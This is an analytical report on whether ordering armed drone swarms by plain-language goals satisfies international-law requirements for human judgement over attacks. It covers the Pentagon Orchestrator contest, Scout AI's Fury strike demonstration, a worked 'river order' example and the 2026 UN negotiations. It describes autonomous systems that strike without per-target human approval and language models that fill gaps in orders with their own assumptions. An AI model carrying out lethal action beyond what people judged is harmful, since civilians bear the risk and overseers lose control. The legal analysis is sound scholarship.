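# Whether ordering weapons by stated goals satisfies the requirement for human judgement over specific attacks

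## Giving weapons a goal in words

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Some naval guns have shot down incoming missiles this way since the 1980s, but only over a small area of sea and against a narrow range of objects. Armed forces are now working on software with a much wider remit. It turns an order in everyday speech, like one an officer might give a platoon, into coordinated action by a group of armed drones. Goal-level tasking means telling a weapon system in ordinary language what to achieve and within what limits, without choosing the individual targets.

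The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, and many states hold that people must judge particular attacks, not only the mission as a whole. An operator who tells a group of drones what to stop, where and for how long has exercised some judgement. The dispute is over whether that judgement covers a strike on a particular vehicle the operator has never seen.

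Flying a drone by hand raises no such doubt. The pilot watches the camera picture, picks out the truck or the trench, and steers the drone into it. Ukrainian units work like this. For all but the simplest tasks, at least one trained person directs each drone by remote control, which Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* calls labour-intensive. Many commanders cannot spare the troops for this, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* identifies that shortage as a larger obstacle for the US military than buying the drones.

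Software can also take over the flying while a person still chooses the targets. In the US military's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, on 8 January 2026, one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. The accounts disagree about who chose the targets, which is the point that matters for human judgement, and Auterion was in the better position to know. If the company is right, a person approved three particular objects. Under goal-level tasking, the operator would have described what to hit without designating the tanks, and the leader drone would have searched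 for objects that matched.

A spoken order can still name a single target, so speech alone does not amount to goal-level tasking. In *Team Players*, Strachan imagines a watch officer who talks to a group of underwater vehicles guarding a seabed cable. The officer sends them to investigate one sonar contact, looks at the images they return, hears that the shape matches a known Chinese craft at 98 per cent, and then speaks the order to strike that contact, with an authorisation code. The officer still picks the one object that the vehicle destroys. A weapon with a menu, on which the operator ticks "tanks" and draws a box on a map, would raise much the same legal issue as a spoken goal. Plain language lets people give far more kinds of order than any menu would hold, without special training.

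### The Orchestrator challenge

The best-documented attempt to build such software is an American prize contest that opened on 13 January 2026. Its sponsors are the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies; the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under US Special Operations Command; and the US Navy. The DAWG continues work from Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, which missed its delivery goal in August 2025. The DIU's launch announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offers up to $100 million, probably split among several winners. The software must turn a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions that vehicles of any make can execute. According to NextGen Defense, it must also fuse data so that the whole fleet acts together.

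Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the DAWG, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". This seems to describe ordering weapons by goal, since it doesn't list targets separately, although a desired effect can be the sinking of one named ship.

The sample orders that DIU gave to companies are milder. One puts five craft into a formation. Another, which Strachan quotes, singles out one ship: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". A third tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This order comes closest to the disputed case, because the software has to classify something as a threat before the condition can apply. It leaves out what the vehicles should do next, and none of the three orders calls for a strike.

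Weapons enter the contest in its later stages. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) describes five phases over six months, starting with code alone and finishing with live demonstrations. One of the later phases covers "target-related awareness and sharing", and the contest ends with what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes this to mean that the work runs through target acquisition to engagement, the military term for the strike itself. DIU's acting deputy director, Michael Dodd, said at the launch that the software would directly affect the fleet's "lethality". Companies had until 25 January to apply and had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection. Those that fail a phase drop out, none can join late, and those that succeed can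 go straight on to follow-on contracts.

One requirement bears directly on human judgement, because enemy jamming or a hill may block the radio link between operator and drones. The guidance to companies, as Breaking Defense quotes it, therefore requires software that can "function effectively under intermittent connectivity" and that may eventually have to run in the field without access to the cloud. The drones then have to carry their own computing power, share what they find and adjust when one of them is lost. The guidance also calls for a display that realistically shows operators the state of the link and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control".

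A drone that needs human approval for every strike cannot strike while the link is down. The guidance does not require strikes to continue during a blackout, when a fleet could hold its fire and still scout, move and keep formation. But a military that wants to keep striking through jamming must have humans make the decisions before the link fails, which pushes it towards setting goals and limits in advance. Donovan also wants the human to have a clear understanding, at all times, of what the system is doing and why. No display can provide that while the drones are out of contact, and the warning about false assumptions of control suggests that the guidance was written with this limit in mind.

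Most of the entrants' names come from press reports based on unnamed sources. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are competing, and DroneDJ reports that they expect to work across the whole project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined through two defence technology companies selected by the Pentagon, and that its role is limited to translating voice commands. Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, which Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) traced through company records. Anthropic also bid while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The Decoder notes that several defence officials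 were uneasy too, and wanted generative AI to translate commands but have no control over how the drones behave.

The contest has not yet produced a public result. On 19 November 2026, ten months into a competition planned for six, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish results on completion. The announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), does not name a winner or mention whether any entrant has reached the final phase. It quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL with a senior post in the Pentagon's unmanned systems work, who said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". An operator can be at the centre in that sense without having seen any of the things the drones strike.

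### A language model carries an order through to a strike

In February 2026, Scout AI, a company founded in California in 2024, released a video of its Fury system directing a ground vehicle and several aerial drones in an attack on a vehicle. Older autonomous systems follow if-then scripts. Fury uses models that turn words and camera images into actions, so it can work around obstacles it wasn't programmed to handle, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. In the article's example, if Fury were told to "find the red vehicle", it would work out how to search and could send other drones ahead as scouts.

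By Scout AI's own account (2026), the commander in the demonstration entered an objective, and Fury drew up a plan that the commander had to approve before anything moved. Fury then gave each machine its task, followed progress through video and position data, and changed the plan as the situation changed. When one of the drones identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and put the remaining actions in order by itself. The mission ended with a damage assessment. TechSpot reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and a rough measure of its size) did the planning and delegated to models about a tenth as large aboard the vehicles. The demonstration included a real strike with an explosive drone.

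The commander approved a plan. Scout AI writes that a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", but mentions no second approval between the drone's identification of the vehicle and the explosion. The company does not print the order, but it refers to "the target vehicle" in the singular, and the commander may well have described one particular vehicle known to be there. In that case, the drones were searching for an object that a person had already chosen. The film is promotional, and a single success does not show how often the system would hit the wrong thing. The film does show that a language model can turn an order given in words into a live strike on real hardware.

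### The river order, step by step

Neither Swarm Forge nor the Fury film had the features that make the legal question hard, which are an unknown number of possible targets, a span of hours and an operator who sees none of them. An invented order supplies all of these:

> For the next two hours, stop armoured vehicles from crossing the river between the two bridges. Stay inside the marked box, keep 300 metres from the village, and use no more than eight munitions.

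The operator sees a map, not the vehicles. The order is a class order because it names a type of target and an area and leaves the system to find targets of that type. An effect-only order would name only a result, such as keeping the enemy on the far bank, so the system would also have to work out what type of target to strike.

The operator gives the order by speaking or typing the two sentences and drawing the box. The screen shows the river, the bridges, the village and perhaps some symbols for earlier sightings. At this point the operator fixes the period, the box, the distance from the village, the number of munitions and the words "armoured vehicles", and will fix little else later.

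**The structured task.** A language model turns the sentences into labelled fields that machines can process. Fury writes its instructions in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each label with a value. Some of the river order converts directly. Two hours becomes a start and an end time, the box becomes a list of coordinates, and eight munitions becomes the number 8. Other parts need interpretation. The model has to set the edge of the village before it can measure 300 metres from it, and turn "stop" into an action, which might mean destroying every vehicle or only the first in a column. Language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions, as Strachan warns. A well-designed screen would show the operator the result, for instance by drawing the 300-metre line on the map. The operator could then correct it, but would not review any assumption missing from the screen.

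The orchestrator assigns tasks to the vehicles. It might send two drones to watch the approaches to the bridges and hold four armed ones behind the near bank. The operator sees the plan as symbols and routes, and approves or rejects it. If the system can then select and strike targets without further human action, the approval also counts as its activation. If the system must instead ask before each strike, it is never activated in this sense, and the operator is back to approving individual targets. The plan can also change after approval, since software like Fury reassigns vehicles as events unfold. The operator has therefore approved an initial plan and a set of limits on whatever replaces it.

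A drone told to search for "armoured vehicles" needs a target profile, a general description, such as a shape or heat signature, that a sensor reading must match before the weapon strikes. Engineers and military staff would normally prepare profiles long before the operation, from images and recordings of known vehicles. The operator selects one or more profiles by stating a goal, and probably sees only a label for each. If the drone uses a model that compares camera images directly with words, there may be no separately written profile for an operator or a lawyer to inspect beforehand.

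Forty minutes into the two-hour window, a vehicle drives down to the river. A drone's camera picks it up, and the software scores how well the image fits the target profile. The conditions for a strike are met if the score passes a threshold and the vehicle is inside the box, far enough from the village and within the two hours. A lower threshold causes the software to mistake more tractors for tanks, and a higher one causes it to miss more tanks, but the order doesn't specify the threshold. The operator sees at most a new symbol on the map, and only while the link holds. Strachan's watch officer heard "ninety-eight percent" and then decided to strike, whereas here the same score would trigger the strike without a further human decision.

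An armed drone flies at the vehicle and explodes, or releases a munition, and the count falls from eight to seven. If the operator is watching and the link is up, they may have a few seconds to call off the strike. Otherwise they learn of it from the damage report. The system keeps searching until the munitions or the two hours run out, so the last strike may come almost two hours after the operator last had to act.

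### Attacks and the three rules on them

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought, and most of its rules on the use of force apply to attacks. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Strikes under the river order are therefore attacks, even though the order's purpose is defensive.

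Three rules apply to every attack. Distinction permits strikes only on military targets, so an attacker may strike the tank but not the farmer's tractor. Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain the attacker expects. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to take feasible care to avoid civilian harm, for example by checking what the target is, choosing a smaller weapon or calling off a strike if the facts turn out to be different.

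The river order contains a stand-in for each of these. "Armoured vehicles" stands in for distinction, on the assumption that any vehicle fitting the profile is military. The 300 metres are a precaution, and also a rough way of keeping civilian harm low without knowing where civilians will be. These stand-ins can fail even when the system follows the order exactly. Suppose a tank stops on the bank beside a bus full of people leaving the village, 400 metres from the nearest house. The tank is armoured, inside the box and far enough from the village. But whether a strike on it would be proportionate depends on the danger to the people on the bus, which the order doesn't cover.

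Article 49 also leaves open how to count attacks. Eight strikes in two hours under one order could be one attack, which the operator judged when approving the plan, or eight, all of which the operator approved before any target had come into view.

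## What the law and the UN texts require of human judgement

No treaty in force explicitly requires a person to judge each attack by an autonomous weapon. Those who think the law requires it cite Additional Protocol I, which gives people duties before and during every attack. They also cite texts that states have negotiated at the United Nations in Geneva, most recently a report from September 2026.

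### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 of the Protocol assigns duties of precaution and proportionality to particular people. Under its second paragraph, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must also weigh that harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The paragraph requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify who must do this.

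The operator who gave the river order falls under this paragraph, because approving the plan and its limits is a decision to attack. How much the operator must verify depends on how one counts attacks. If the order launches a single attack on whatever armour tries to cross, the operator could use reconnaissance and intelligence reports to check beforehand that only enemy armour uses that stretch of river. If each strike is a separate attack, someone has to do everything feasible to check each vehicle, and the operator doesn't see any of them.

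The word "feasible" limits the duty. Protocols to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, define feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An operator whose radio link has failed can't practicably look at a camera picture. But Article 57 also covers the choice of weapons and tactics, so it applies to the earlier decision to use a weapon on a mission where nobody would be able to look. An army with the crews to keep a person watching would find it hard to argue that verification was impossible.

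The duty to call off an attack raises a similar problem. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, an operator out of radio contact has no duty to stop the strike on the tank beside the bus, and perhaps nobody else does either. The longer a system runs without contact, the more its attacks depend on the judgement people made before it set off.

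### What states had agreed before 2026

The parties to the CCW negotiate on autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, so any state can block a text. In 2019 the group concluded that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of such weapons complies with international law. It added that compliance requires people to make "certain judgements in good faith", based on their assessment of the information available to them at the time.

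Commanders have long been judged on whether they acted in good faith on the information available to them, which protects them from being condemned with hindsight. On goal-level tasking, the sentence supports both sides. The operator who gave the river order made a judgement in good faith, using the map and the reports on the screen. But the operator had no information about the vehicle that arrived forty minutes later, and so made no judgement about it. The 2019 text doesn't specify which judgements count as "certain judgements", or whether "the time" means the time of the order or of the strike.

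In 2023 the group became more practical. It said states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. A commander can set these limits in advance, without seeing a target.

From 2024 the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, steered the talks with a "rolling text", a draft that changed after each round. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the version of November 2024 would have banned systems operating without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. By 18 December 2025, the  treated such judgement and control as something "needed to ensure" that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the UN's term) comply with the law. The draft then listed measures by which states should provide it:

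- operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations, in particular as regards the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets;
- make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of strikes the system may carry out autonomously;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission;
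- make it possible to deactivate the system in time, or have it destroy or neutralise itself;
- keep the system within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The same draft prohibited the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. None of this was final, and the draft included a warning that no part of it had reached consensus until every part had.

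### The last week of negotiation

The Chair turned the rolling text into a draft report on 7 July 2026 and circulated further suggestions in August, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC thought the summer draft strong enough to be the basis for a binding treaty, and in August it urged states to preserve the draft's elements as a baseline (ICRC, 2026).

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the Chair, in den Bosch, presented another revision. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations disputed single verbs. The revision dropped one paragraph, which Austria described as covering manufacturing, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The Chair also stopped asking states to ensure that people understand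 these systems, and asked only that the systems can be understood. Switzerland called the result the minimum it needed, and Brazil said that any further dilution would be untenable.

The document was weakened further on the final day, when US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Chair had the clock stopped, a diplomatic device for finishing on the official date, so the report is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

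### What the adopted report requires

The report keeps a requirement for human judgement. Presenting it to diplomats the following week, in den Bosch said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

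The wording had changed from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" now modifies only "judgement", so a government could argue that limits built into software provide the control. Human Rights Watch, however, reads the report as affirming the need for human control as well. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye's understanding doesn't bind other states, but it would allow an operator to be out of contact for part of a mission.

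日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest public summary of the measures. States are to operate LAWS under a responsible human chain of command and control. They are to set appropriate limits on the operation's scale, target types, duration and geographical area, and ensure, where feasible, that the system can be stopped or disabled. They should also guard against biased data and models, and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine.

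The river order does well here because it sets a limit of each kind. An effect-only order would do worse because it leaves open what the system may strike unless the operator adds a limit. The provision on stopping the system is harder to apply during jamming, when a recall signal can't reach the drones. A fixed end time would at least keep them from striking indefinitely.

Paragraph 36D, in the numbering Türkiye used on the last evening, covers changes to mission parameters. The 3 September draft had made "material" changes the test because the Chair found words such as "substantially" too vague. Türkiye reads the paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. Under that reading, software like Fury could send a different drone to the northern bridge without new human approval, but couldn't extend the mission into a third hour. The rule is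 less clear if the software first interprets "stop" as disabling the lead vehicle and later as destroying the whole column. The operator never set that parameter separately, so a lawyer would first have to decide whether the system had changed the order or only interpreted it.

The Chair also told the diplomats that the safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring the particular operator to understand them. The legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, but *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (*EJIL: Talk!*, 2026) also argues that even the report's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves key questions unresolved.

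### What states took out

According to the Post, as relayed by IANS, negotiators deleted a provision that would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Of the deletions, this one matters most for goal-level tasking, because an operator who sees only a map could hardly have met the requirement. The Post based its account on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, and Human Rights Watch's list of deletions doesn't include this one.

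If the account is right, states could not agree to include a requirement to review each target in the text, but this doesn't show they agreed that the law permits attacks without such a review. A delegation may strike out a sentence because it thinks the sentence misstates the law, or because it doesn't want the sentence to appear later in a treaty.

According to Human Rights Watch, references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were among those removed from the final text. Explainability and traceability would have helped investigators reconstruct how the words "armoured vehicles" led to a strike on a tractor, and who was responsible. The final text also omits earlier references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of the weapons, and it narrows the legal framework from international law in general to IHL. Omitting design and development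 matters here because target profiles and score thresholds are set at that stage.

It is less clear whether the final text kept the December draft's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC says that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not enter the final text. The ICRC may mean a wider ban than the one in the December draft, which required people to be able to anticipate and limit effects only as IHL requires in the circumstances. Existing law already contains much of the December ban. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that use a method or means whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, and nobody can weigh expected civilian harm without some ability to anticipate it.

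### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE could only make recommendations, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with them. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. It endorsed the elements in the GGE's report and gave the group until 2028 to turn them into an instrument, but did not decide whether that instrument will be binding.

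日本時事新聞 reports widely differing proposals. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Another proposal called for states to negotiate a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes how this proposal was weakened overnight. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 in the morning. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

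The GGE will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Both descriptions have some basis, because the mandate has expanded from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself, but any state can still block the instrument.

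Support for a treaty grew during the year, although the published counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them CCW parties. Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 after the September session, including 70 of the 128 parties. By the middle of the Review Conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

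The largest majority was in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority vote. On 29 October it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. States that voted for the call do not necessarily support a binding treaty, and none of these majorities can overrule an objection inside the CCW.

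### Which parts bind

| Requirement | Source | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Verify targets, limit and weigh civilian harm, call off unlawful attacks | Article 57(2) | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I; other states answer to customary law |
| Do not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Existing IHL, repeated in UN texts | Binding |
| Exercise control and human judgement | GGE reports of 2019 and 2026 | Agreed language; binding only as far as existing law already requires it |
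| Limit target types, time, area and scale; control changes to parameters | GGE report of 2026 | Agreed measures with no binding force of their own |
| Review each target that AI identifies | Reportedly deleted in September 2026 | None from the report; any such duty must come from existing law |

The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally required, still binds all three, and the ICRC holds that the main duties in Article 57 are part of it. Türkiye avoided conceding this. It said that the report's "must" sentences reflect only existing obligations, apply to each state only as far as that state is already bound, and do not prove settled custom. Its examples of "must" paragraphs left out the one containing the measures, but it said the list was incomplete.

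France pointed out on 3 September that the report was not a treaty, and Portugal said that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law. UN General Assembly resolutions don't create treaty duties either. When the Assembly reaffirmed that weapons unable to comply with IHL must not be used, it was repeating a rule that already binds states.

The requirement of control and human judgement is harder to classify as existing or new law. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the Chair moved it from the draft's section on existing IHL to the one on obligations specific to LAWS, which suggests that the Chair saw it as more than a restatement. Türkiye says that it adds nothing to existing law. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the form that control takes.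 Article 57 implies at least some human judgement, because it gives its duties to people who plan and decide on attacks, but it doesn't specify how close to the strike that judgement must come.

A military lawyer assessing the river order therefore has to start from Article 57 or its customary equivalent. The report's measures can still help show which precautions states consider practicable. For example, an operator who set no time limit would have trouble arguing that setting one was not feasible.

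## The Red Cross view that every possible strike must be judged beforehand

The ICRC accepts that people can make the legal judgement before a weapon goes into action, provided they judge every strike it could then carry out. It sets out this view most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper that it reissued with an executive summary that December.

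### From human duties to every possible strike

States and armed groups are abstract entities, so only people can apply the law on their behalf. Machines can do technical work, such as scoring how well an image fits a target profile, but a person has to determine whether the thing in the image is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to be lawful. The paper holds that the person who launches the weapon, not the weapon itself, makes the decision to attack and stays accountable for it.

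A gunner who fires at a tank knows which tank it is, where it stands and roughly when the shell will land, and can ask whether that strike is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target, and probably won't know what it is or exactly when and where the strike will happen. The ICRC (2021) described autonomous weapons as weapons that "fire themselves" when an object or person triggers them, and noted that some people consider landmines a crude example.

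Since nobody has to act again after activation, the ICRC concludes that people can make the legal assessment only beforehand. It counts each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. The user doesn't yet know which of the possible strikes will happen, so commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, over the whole area and active period. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

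For many uses, a commander cannot judge every possible strike beforehand. A weapon that can hit anything shaped like a truck, anywhere in a city, for a week, has more possible strikes than any commander could think through. Strict limits matter in the ICRC's argument because they reduce the number of possible strikes and so make the judgement possible. If a ship's gun fires only at objects that approach at the speed of a missile over empty sea, the captain can judge all its likely strikes together.

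The paper gives an example similar to the river order. A commander activates a weapon against a type of enemty troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it too. The ICRC regards this as an indiscriminate attack. It takes the same view if the commander doesn't know what else might trigger the weapon, and compares using a system with unforeseeable effects to "blind firing". On this reasoning, the attack would be unlawful even if it happened to harm no civilians.

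Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that software may follow the law better than frightened or tired soldiers. In 2021 the ICRC answered that people use the weapon in either case, so the right comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who attack targets they have not specifically chosen. That is a fair answer on who must judge. The ICRC also claimed, without offering measurements, that autonomous weapons weaken precision and accuracy. A good sensor might well mistake fewer tractors for tanks than a gunner does at night, but the duty to judge possible strikes doesn't depend on which is more accurate.

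### Control of effects

Readers can easily take the ICRC's public language to mean that a person must see and approve each target. For example, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the Review Conference, urges states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate told the GGE session in September that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". The ICRC doesn't consider this requirement new, because users already have to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. The delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself.

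The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons, which a duty to see each target would do by definition. The operator at the river could therefore meet the ICRC's standard while looking only at a map, but would have to know enough about the box, the traffic and the weapon to rule out any unlawful strike they could reasonably foresee.

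The operator's duties don't end at activation. The Chair's draft at the time allowed direct or indirect control "provided they determine" that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy this wording by making a determination in good faith, even if no one could constrain the weapon afterwards. Norway thought that a determination before activation would sometimes be enough, but that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess as circumstances change. The ICRC shared New Zealand's concern that compliance should carry through into action.

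The ICRC claims that people can assess strikes only before activation. The position paper also states that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues. These claims are slightly in tension, but they are compatible if the operator judges the possible strikes beforehand and then watches for signs that the judgement was wrong, which requires a working communications link.

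### The limits on targets and use

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military objectives by nature. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by nature. A hotel may qualify while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may qualify when enemy forces are about to cross it.

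One reason for the restriction is that a tank's status changes less than a hotel's. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus would look the same to a sensor both times. Objects built for military use are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A submarine's sonar signature differs from a merchant ship's, but a utility truck that soldiers have taken over can look just like one carrying fleeing civilians. An object's purpose is even harder to put into a target profile because it depends on what the enemy intends to do.

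The restriction wouldn't settle the case of the tank beside the bus, because a strike on something that is by nature a military objective can still be disproportionate.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. In its position paper, the ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may make much the same movements as one preparing to fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be helping the enemy, and so lose protection for that time, or may just be a thief. The ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any target profile that represents people. It would not cover a profile of a tank, although the ICRC's argument about surrender also applies to the crew inside.

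For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC also wants limits on:

- where they operate, so that no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- how long they operate, over what area, and how many engagements they can carry out;
- how far they can act unsupervised, with people able to intervene and deactivate them in time, to the maximum extent feasible.

The Red Cross sets no figures for time or area. At the September session, its delegate said that the details would vary from case to case but that none of the measures in the draft was optional. The delegate also asked the Chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Norway agreed, because requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. Denmark welcomed the limit's deletion.

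Finally, the ICRC would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. Weapons that take orders in plain language may violate this rule before any of the others, because of the software needed to carry out those orders.

### Existing law and proposed law

The ICRC derives the duty to judge all possible strikes from existing law. It also derives the core of the ban on unpredictable weapons from existing law, which already forbids weapons that users can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they can't limit. It also holds that, under the principle of distinction, autonomous weapons may be used only against targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike.

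The ICRC's flat rules go further than existing law, which doesn't forbid every autonomous attack on a person or every use of an autonomous weapon with civilians nearby. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations, but that risk does not amount to a legal ban. Its working paper therefore describes some of the rules it wants as "additional and complementary" to existing law. The ICRC complained that the Chair's draft report had no ban on targeting people and had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature found in earlier versions.

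Landmines are the ICRC's main precedent for moving from general duties to absolute rules. A 1980 protocol restricted their use, and in 1996 states added requirements for fencing and monitoring, and limits on how long some mines stay active. Most states still found these rules insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned those mines by treaty in 1997. The precedent supports a new treaty, but it also suggests that the earlier general rules did not amount to a ban.

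| Limit | Legal basis, as the ICRC sees it | The river order |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Existing law, which a treaty should spell out | Leaves unsaid |
| No targeting of people | New ban | Meets |
| Only military objectives by nature | New restriction; existing law already calls for targets with a stable status | Mostly meets |
| No civilians present | New restriction | Fails, unless the army has cleared the box |
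| Limits on time, area and number of strikes | Existing law calls for limits tight enough to judge every strike; a treaty would require each kind | Sets all three |
| Supervision and deactivation, or self-destruction | The duty to call off attacks exists; a treaty would add design requirements | Leaves unsaid |

"Armoured vehicles" is a slightly too broad category to meet the restriction on targets. Tanks and troop carriers are military by nature, but armies also use armoured ambulances, which the law protects, and journalists and aid workers sometimes travel in armoured cars. If an order specified only the desired effect, the software might choose to destroy a bridge, which is not a military objective by nature.

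The order is weakest on the presence of civilians, because its margin protects only the houses. In 2021 the ICRC cited the high seas far from shipping lanes, and areas from which an army can effectively exclude civilians, as places where the risk is easier to manage. The banks of a river beside an inhabited village are not like either. The same order might be acceptable if the army had emptied the village and closed the roads.

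Limiting an attack to two hours, a marked box and eight munitions restricts the right things, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the limits are tight enough. The ICRC cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions as one possible baseline. To fall outside that treaty's ban, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object. Eight is below ten, but the treaty's limit applies to the contents of one munition and doesn't cover what a group of drones can do over two hours.

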